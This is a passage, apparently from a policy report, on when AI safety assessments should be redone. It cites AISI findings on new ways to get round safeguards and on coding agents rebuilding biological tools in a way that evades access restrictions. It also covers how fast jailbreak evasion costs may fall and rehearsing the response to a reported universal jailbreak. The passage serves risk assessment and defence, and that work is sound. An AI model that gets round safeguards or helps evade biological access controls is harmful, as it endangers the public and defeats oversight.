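Some of these events are already standard reasons to test again. For example, UK AISI has listed new software for running AI agents and new ways to get round safeguards. In 2026, AISI found that letting agents use more computing power changed their measured capability, so an unchanged model can become more dangerous when customers can afford to run it for longer. AISI has also tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild biological tools from published papers. If they can, an attacker could get round restrictions on who may use the originals.

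An assessment also needs an expiry date, because some changes are too gradual to set off any alarm. FAR.AI plans to update its results with each major model release, but a developer may change its filters several times between releases. How often to retest depends on how fast the estimates change. If a safeguard's evasion cost could halve every three months, a developer that tests annually might be relying on a figure 16 times too high by the end of the year.

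Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers rehearse their response before release. A tester could report a working universal jailbreak without warning, and the developer could time how long its staff take to confirm the report, repair the safeguards and, if the repair fails, cut off access. If the response takes six weeks, a safety case that allows one month for it is wrong, even if its other estimates are right.
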